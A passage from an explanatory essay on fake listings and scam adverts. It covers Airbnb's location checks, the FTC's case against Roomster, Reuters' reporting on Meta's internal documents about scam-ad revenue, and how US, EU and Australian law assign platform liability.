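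Airbnb used to be stricter about verification. In early 2024, it could block the calendars of hosts in selected countries who ignored a request to verify, according to Skift (2024). According to Airbnb's *Pārbauda jūsu sludinājumu*, a Latvian help page from that April, a new listing could not go online until the host had completed any check Airbnb asked for. By June 2026, verification was optional for most listings.

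Airbnb has published few results. In March 2024, Skift reported that Airbnb had verified nearly 1.5 million of its 7.7 million listings, or just under 20%. There seems to be no later figure. Airbnb also said that it had removed 59,000 fake listings in 2023 and blocked another 157,000. KPCW's *Airbnb says it's cracking down on fake listings* (2023) reported those numbers in September, so they can't cover the full year, although later reports treat them as an annual total. Neither number measures how many fakes the location check caught or missed.

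The check proves access to a home but not the right to let it. Someone who books a flat for one night, or who has the code to its lockbox, could take the photographs and film the street sign. Airbnb says it can't guarantee a verified listing's location or the host's access to it.

SC Media's *Airbnb scams surge 30x as criminals hijack legitimate host accounts* (2026) describes criminals who take over accounts with years of good reviews and use them to advertise homes that do not exist. Checking the location of every new listing would make this harder, but checking the host's identity at sign-up would not, because the account belonged to an honest host then.

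### What the checks prove and what they cost

| Check | What it proves | Cost to an honest trader | Privacy | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcard | Someone can collect mail there | A few days' wait | The platform learns the address | Rent a mailbox |
| Phone code | Someone can answer that number | A few minutes | Little intrusion | Trick an employee into reading out the code |
| Video of a business | The premises exist and the person filming has access | Several minutes, and harder without premises | The platform sees inside a workplace or home | Props, or possibly generated video |
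| Business register | A company with that name or number exists | Little, if already registered | The company's details may be public | Copy a real company's number |
| EU registration number | A host has declared a home, which officials may have checked | A form and sometimes a fee | The authority holds the host's identity and address | Copy the number from a real listing |
| Airbnb location check | The home exists and the host has access | Two photographs or a few short videos | Airbnb sees the rooms and precise location | Film during a short stay |
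| Property record and identity check | The advertiser owns the home | Finding documents, with extra steps for agents and tenants who sublet | The platform holds sensitive documents | Use a stolen identity |

Only the last of these comes close to proving a right to let, and even an owner may need permission from the building or the city. That check is also the most intrusive. A platform that collects thousands of identity documents becomes a target for thieves, who could use them to pass the same check elsewhere. Publishing the address of someone who works from home reveals where they live, which is especially dangerous for anyone hiding from a violent former partner. A platform can verify such an address privately, but then customers have to trust its badge.

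The burden falls mainly on honest people because most listings are genuine. In the earlier example of 100,000 rental listings, of which 1.5% were fake, a ten-minute check on every listing would take honest landlords about 16,400 hours, or 11 hours for each fake on the site. If the site checked only the listings its software had flagged, honest landlords would spend about 820 hours, or 36 minutes for each fake flagged, but the 150 fakes the software missed would go unchecked.

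### Events and places that nobody registers

None of these checks would have stopped the post about the Buckingham Palace market. The person who made it had no listing to verify and took no payment, and nobody has to register a free event before posting about it. Councils keep records of some road closures and street-trading licences, but a small fair on private land may need neither, and few visitors would know where to find the records. A missing permit is therefore weak evidence that a village fair is fake, but much stronger evidence that a parade through central Dublin is.

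Natural features are slightly easier to check, because many governments publish lists of official place names. Weldborough's hot springs would be missing from such a list, but so might a real swimming hole that only local people use. A chatbot could at least tell a traveller when it finds no map, park authority or nearby business that mentions the place.

A platform could ask accounts with large audiences to link their event posts to a page from the venue or organiser before it recommends those posts to strangers. A small organiser without a website would need another way to qualify, such as confirmation from the hall. Someone promoting the palace market could only have linked to the Royal Collection Trust's announcement, which now includes a note that the shop is not a Christmas market.

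## What Roomster and Meta stood to gain or lose

A platform can ask landlords to prove that they may let a home, or advertisers to prove who they are, but these checks cost money and may drive customers away. Roomster, an American site for finding rooms and roommates, said it had checked its listings. People could view them for free but needed a paid subscription to contact whoever had posted one, so Roomster could sell subscriptions through invented listings as easily as through real ones.

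On 30 August 2022, the FTC and six states (California, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York) sued Roomster, its owners John Shriber and Roman Zaks, and Jonathan Martinez, who sold app reviews. According to a court ruling reproduced on FindLaw, *Federal Trade Commission v. Roomster Corp*, the plaintiffs alleged that Roomster advertised "millions of verified listings" but published a listing immediately if its software recognised the street address.

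Investigators tested whether Roomster checked its listings by advertising a flat at the address of a US Postal Service facility. According to The Real Deal (2022), they set the rent below the market rate, and nobody from Roomster contacted them to check the listing. It stayed up for months. Because the address was real, software that checked only for a valid address would not have rejected it.

The FTC and the states also alleged that Roomster had bought more than 20,000 reviews from Martinez for its apps. He allegedly posted them in "drip campaigns", with random numbers at random times, so that the app stores would not notice a sudden burst. One order was for 800 reviews at no more than 15 or 20 a day. The plaintiffs alleged that these reviews hid real complaints about fake listings, and that Roomster or its affiliates had advertised nonexistent homes on Craigslist to bring people to the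 site.

A Roomster spokesperson told The Real Deal that Martinez had "completely misrepresented his services". In court, the company argued that it had not known the reviews might be fake, and that it had removed its verification claims by early 2020, after learning of the investigation.

### What the court decided and what Roomster paid

No court decided whether the allegations were true. Judge McMahon refused to dismiss the case in February 2023, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are correct and asks only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. McMahon thought the complaint's claim that Martinez could supply hundreds of five-star reviews on a schedule strongly suggested that real users had not written them.

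The ruling states in one place that Martinez settled without admitting or denying anything, but in another that he had admitted taking part in the scheme. The judge may have been referring to the settlement's requirement that he tell Apple and Google that Roomster had paid him for reviews. He also had to pay $100,000, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

Roomster and its owners settled in August 2023, also without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Final Judgment* (2023) sets out a judgment of $36.26 million, the amount consumers had allegedly lost. Civil penalties added another $10.9 million, according to the FTC. But the defendants had to pay only $1.6 million, about 3.4% of the total, because they could not afford more. The rest becomes due if they lied about their finances or break the settlement's terms.

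A company that expects to pay 3.4% of a judgment has little reason to fear one, but the owners also accepted permanent restrictions. They may not pay for reviews or falsely present a listing as verified, authentic or available, and they must check their affiliates' marketing at least once a month. Roomster can comply with the ban on false verification claims by no longer making them, which would leave renters better informed about the risk but just as likely to come across a fake room.

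### What Meta's documents contained

Meta is much larger than Roomster and sells advertising rather than access to listings. In November 2025, Reuters published the first of several reports on Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects these reports. In late 2024, Meta had projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.

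This figure included adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it is not an estimate of fraud alone. According to an estimate in another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from scam adverts with clear signs of fraud. Neither figure shows how much Meta earned from adverts for fabricated places.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the estimates were accurate, about 19 in 20 advertisers just below that threshold would be fraudsters. The threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters on the platform. That might be true for Meta, which loses the honest advertiser's business, but it probably isn't for the fraudsters' victims.

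Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to advertise. It sells advertising space by auction, and in 2024 it introduced "penalty bids" for likely fraudsters. In an invented example, an honest shop bids $8 to show an advert and Meta counts only 75% of a suspect's bid, so the suspect has to bid more than $10.67 to win. Some suspects will drop out, so fewer people see their adverts, but Meta earns more from those who stay. Reuters reported that these higher prices offset part of the lost revenue.

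In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost from legitimate adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. The documents also describe "High Value Accounts" that could collect more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules without Meta closing them, while Meta blocked a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after at least eight strikes.

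Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide, even though Meta had found that more than half of the company's adverts broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more, and later cut ties with it. Reuters visited the mountain town, almost two hours from Beijing, where the company had registered its headquarters, and found that the address did not exist.

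### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He said Meta later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to provide it. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to support planned spending on fighting fraud, and went ahead with that spending.

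Stone denied that Meta acted against scams only when regulators forced it to. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, the bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. He also said Meta had greatly increased the number of people working on scam adverts, after earlier layoffs. He said users, honest advertisers and Meta itself all wanted the scams gone. Over 18 months, user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58%, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

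Meta's objection to the 10.1% estimate is reasonable, since rough internal figures can be wrong, but it would be stronger if the company had published the corrected number. The fall in user reports is some evidence of progress, though it could also mean that people have stopped bothering to report. A 2023 document estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of fraudsters messaging them.

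The documents also show that Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. These targets suggest that Meta was not indifferent to fraud but was willing to reduce it slowly to protect its revenue.

### Reported losses on social media

The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts reported losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025, up from $261 million in 2020. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion and romance scams for $298 million. All other scams, including fake shops, jobs and homes, accounted for about $700 million. More than 40% of those who lost money said the scam began when they ordered something they had seen in an advert.

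People reported losing $794 million to scams that started on Facebook, $425 million on WhatsApp and $234 million on Instagram, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Meta owns all three platforms, which together account for about 69% of the total reported losses. These figures don't show that a Facebook user is more likely to meet a fraudster than a user of a smaller network. Many of the scams also began with a message or an unpaid post rather than an advert.

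The FTC's figures show losses growing more slowly, although PPC Land sees no meaningful slowdown. Losses tripled in 2021 and rose only about 10% in 2025. Part of the slowdown may be artificial, because the FTC did not collect reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

### Lawsuits and pressure on Meta

After the first Reuters report, two US senators asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate Meta. In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued the company, alleging that it profited from scams, which Meta disputes. The European Commission sent Meta a formal request for information about scam adverts, and a Commission spokesperson said there were "doubts about compliance".

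In March 2026, IAB Sweden, a trade body for digital advertising, expelled Meta because it thought the company was doing too little about deceptive adverts. The next month, the Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit, filed a class action alleging that Meta had misled Facebook users about their safety while knowingly profiting from fraud.

In February 2026, Meta also sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, accusing them of using celebrities' identities without permission and hiding the real content of their adverts from its reviewers.

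Meta has done well against several of the people suing it. In June 2026, a federal judge in Baltimore dismissed a case about fraudulent property adverts on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta asked a court in August to dismiss another case, over investment adverts that used real advisers' faces. A California judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in what appears to be the same dispute, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

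### Why a platform may remove too little fraud

The two cases fit a more general argument about incentives:

1. Fraud brings the platform revenue.
2. Victims bear the loss.
3. Removing fraud costs money, and some of the people removed will be honest.
4. A platform that follows its own interests will therefore remove less fraud than would be best for everyone.

Suppose that 100 new advertisers join a platform and five are fraudsters. Each advertiser spends $300, and each fraudster takes $2,000 from victims. The platform could check everyone's identity for $20 each, which would stop all five fraudsters but also put off two honest businesses. This would cost the platform $4,100, made up of $2,000 for the checks and $2,100 in lost advertising from those seven advertisers. Victims would save $10,000. If the platform considers only money, it will run the checks only if it has to bear at least 41%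 of the victims' losses.

These numbers are invented except for the $20, the minimum price per advertiser that a verification company quoted to Meta. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

Fraud brought in money for Roomster through subscriptions, if the allegations are right, and for Meta through adverts. But it can also cost a platform money if users stop trusting what they see. Someone who loses a deposit may leave the site, and someone whose dress never arrives may ignore honest adverts. EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* warns that scams could reduce clicks and make advertisers worry about appearing beside fraudulent content.

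So far, these effects don't seem to have outweighed the revenue for Meta. The company has told investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces its revenue and that it expects this to continue. Trust did affect which scams it tackled. In 2022, its staff concentrated on adverts that impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these could reduce engagement and upset public figures and advertisers, who have much more influence than a renter who loses $1,000 to a fake landlord.

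A platform can also miss a great deal of fraud without earning much from it. Craigslist failed to remove about half of the rental scams that researchers found in 2014, although most of its rental adverts were free to post. The cost of finding the scams may have been enough to discourage Craigslist from looking for them. Meta likewise earns no advertising revenue from the fraudsters behind what it calls "organic" scams, such as free listings on Facebook Marketplace. It estimated that its users encountered 22 billion organic scam attempts a day, compared with 15 billion views of high-risk scam adverts.

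The second premise is too simple, because banks refund some victims and so have a reason to demand more from platforms. But these refunds cost platforms nothing, so they shift part of the loss to the banks without changing the platforms' incentives.

The third premise is the hardest to dispute, since any detector of rare fraud will wrongly flag honest people. Yet Google began to verify all its advertisers in 2020 and has checked more than 90% of them. Google sells advertising too, so the incentives don't force every company to make Meta's choice. Google may have expected a bigger benefit from trust, a lower cost or stricter regulation later. Meta's staff concluded in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

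Platforms' lawsuits against fraudsters are weaker evidence against the argument. They may deter some organised groups, but suing a few advertisers costs far less than verifying all of them. A company would have reason to sue whether it wanted to remove most fraud or only the cases that embarrassed it.

### What happened when the incentives changed

Taiwan is a rare test of the argument. In 2024, after Meta had failed to satisfy Taiwan's regulators, the government required large platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta complied. Its staff had written that each unverified scam advert would bring a fine of $180,000, and had calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan.

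In its tests in places that required verification, scam adverts fell immediately by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over the past year, of 96% for investment scam adverts and 94% for impersonation. The ministry counted only those two types, and it had also introduced its own scanning software and a reporting site, so its figures don't measure the effect of verification alone.

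Many of the blocked adverts were also running in other countries, and Meta's system showed them to people there instead. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had moved. A national rule can therefore protect that country's residents while increasing the harm to people elsewhere, at least until other countries adopt the same rule.

China provides a second test, and shows what happened when Meta relaxed its efforts. Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from Chinese companies came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that to 9% in the second half of 2024, which showed that Meta could halve the share within months. After what a document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark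 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### Section 230 and the claims that get past it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This usually protects a platform even if the platform took money to show the information. In 2023, for example, a judge dismissed a case that a user brought against Google after losing money through a scam advert on a search page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Defeats User’s Negligence Claims Over Scam Ad on Website* (2023).

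Roomster tried the same defence and lost, because the plaintiffs were suing over its own conduct. The company had allegedly made the claims about verification, paid for the reviews and helped to place fake adverts on Craigslist. But Judge McMahon wrote in a footnote that Section 230 would protect Roomster from liability for rent money users lost to other users' fake listings. A renter could therefore have a claim for the subscription fee but not for the deposit, which was probably the larger loss.

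Some victims argue instead that a platform broke a promise in its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether such claims can proceed. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed contract claims against Meta over scam adverts in *Calise v. Meta*. A year earlier, a New York federal court had rejected a similar claim in a case about the holiday-rental site Vrbo. Goldman, in *VRBO Qualifies for Section 230*, counts that ruling among a growing number that prevent plaintiffs from using contract claims to get around Section 230.

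Even where courts allow such claims, the victim has to identify a promise the company made. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) describes Meta's argument in another Ninth Circuit appeal that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Facebook users had already told the court that Meta could keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). If Meta wins, other companies will have a reason to promise as little as possible.

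A third route depends on whether the platform helped to create the lure. When Jeff Horwitz of Reuters bought test adverts offering an implausible 10% weekly return, Meta's software suggested ten new versions. Some included AI-generated people, and one promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", a claim Horwitz had not written. If a platform's own model writes the false part of an advert, the platform has a weaker case that somebody else provided it. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a California judge dismissed one lawsuit over Meta's AI tools in June 2026, but the judge relied on federal securities law, so the ruling wouldn't necessarily help Meta in a case about a fake flat.

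Sites that handle bookings can also face duties that sites that only publish listings don't. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule in Santa Monica, California, that barred Airbnb and HomeAway, Vrbo's parent company, from taking bookings for unregistered homes. The court reasoned that the rule concerned the companies' own transactions, not what hosts wrote. American cities can make a booking site confirm that a home is registered, even though Section 230 protects it from many claims about false descriptions in listings.

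### Europe and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose that protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Platforms don't have to monitor everything users post, but they must let people report illegal content, and marketplaces must collect traders' identity details before letting them sell. A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, though the fine doesn't refund victims. The largest platforms can also be fined this much if they fail in their duty to reduce systemic risks.

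EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on payment rules that would shift some fraud losses to platforms more directly. If a platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it, it would have to reimburse a bank that had refunded the victim. These rules do not apply yet. Their main new right to a refund is for customers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank, so a person who authorises a deposit to a fake landlord may not benefit. The platform would also owe nothing if nobody had reported the advert before the victim paid.

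Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, goes further. It requires companies in the sectors it covers to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties. But the duties begin only when the government designates a sector and the relevant rules take effect. The government chose to start with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media and paid search advertising. That first group would include Facebook but might not include a website like Roomster.

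| Rules | What can make a platform liable | Deposit paid for a fake flat | Post about the palace market |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 230 | Its own false claims or content, and in some courts a broken promise | Usually not, if another user wrote the listing | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Ignoring known illegal content, or failing in its other duties | Possibly, after a report | Doubtful, as the post may be legal |
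| EU payment rules, not yet applicable | Leaving known fraud online when a bank has refunded the victim | Only if the bank had to give a refund | No |
| Australia's framework, once it applies to the platform | Failing to take reasonable steps against scams | Yes, if it failed | Doubtful |

### Posts that take no money from anyone

None of these rules clearly covers the Christmas market outside Buckingham Palace, because there was no fraudulent transfer for a bank to refund. In the EU, somebody could report a similar post, but the platform's duty to remove it depends on whether it breaks a law. A false claim about a free event is often legal, especially if the person who posted it believed it or wasn't running a business.

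The Australian law comes closest. It defines a scam as an attempt to deceive someone that would cause loss or harm if it succeeded, including by obtaining personal information or a benefit from them. A wasted train fare is a loss, but the creator did not receive the fare and, as far as anyone knows, did not intend anyone to spend it. A court could reasonably decide either way, unless the creator believed the market existed, in which case there would be no deception.

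Meta's own rules can have similar gaps. In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A post about a fake market with free entry was even less likely to break the rules than one selling fake tickets.

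A platform also has little financial reason to remove such a post. It earns money from the adverts around the post and pays none of the travel costs of the people it misleads. Refusing to pay creators for false posts about places would remove some of their incentive, but would not affect accounts that earn from sponsors. Requiring platforms to label or correct a post after the venue reports it would fit these cases better than requiring them to refund victims. The Royal Collection Trust could have sent one report with a link to its denial, and the platform could have shown that denial to everyone who saw a copy of the post.

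### The risk of removing too much

The main objection to making platforms pay for fraud is that they would remove honest people to protect themselves. In the earlier example, an advertiser spends $300, and the platform must refund $2,000 whenever it keeps a fraudster. On average, the platform gains from keeping an advertiser only if the chance of fraud is below 15%. It would ban advertisers above that threshold, even though about 85% of those just above it would be honest.

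Suppose that advertising also brings an honest business $1,700 in profit. If we count that profit, the platform's $300 and the victims' losses, it would be best to ban an advertiser only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 54%. A platform with no liability bans too few advertisers because it ignores the victims. Full liability would make it ban too many, because it would still ignore the profits of honest businesses. Those extra bans would hurt new landlords and small shops most, since they have no record to show that they are honest.

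Supporters of liability reply that a law can make platforms pay only when they ignored a report or skipped a reasonable check, as the European and Australian rules do. A careful platform is then not liable for every fraud it misses, so it has less reason to ban people on weak evidence, although competitors can send false reports. They add that a platform can ask for proof instead of banning anyone. In the example, checking all 100 advertisers saves victims $10,000. The checks cost $7,500 in total, counting both the platform's expenses and the profit lost by the two honest businesses that gave up.

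Appeals can correct some mistakes. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain removals and let people challenge them, though small companies are exempt from parts of this. Limiting liability to paid adverts and listings, where the platform already has a business relationship with the person posting, would also protect ordinary conversation, but it would leave out the palace market and many fake flats in Facebook groups.

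Australia has tried to encourage quick action by protecting companies that block something in good faith while they investigate it. The block must be proportionate, and the company must lift it promptly if the activity turns out not to be a scam. The protection lasts for up to 28 days. A landlord who can let the flat next month can tolerate that delay. But if a platform hides a real Christmas fair's advert on 1 December and investigates for the full 28 days, the fair will be over before the advert comes back.
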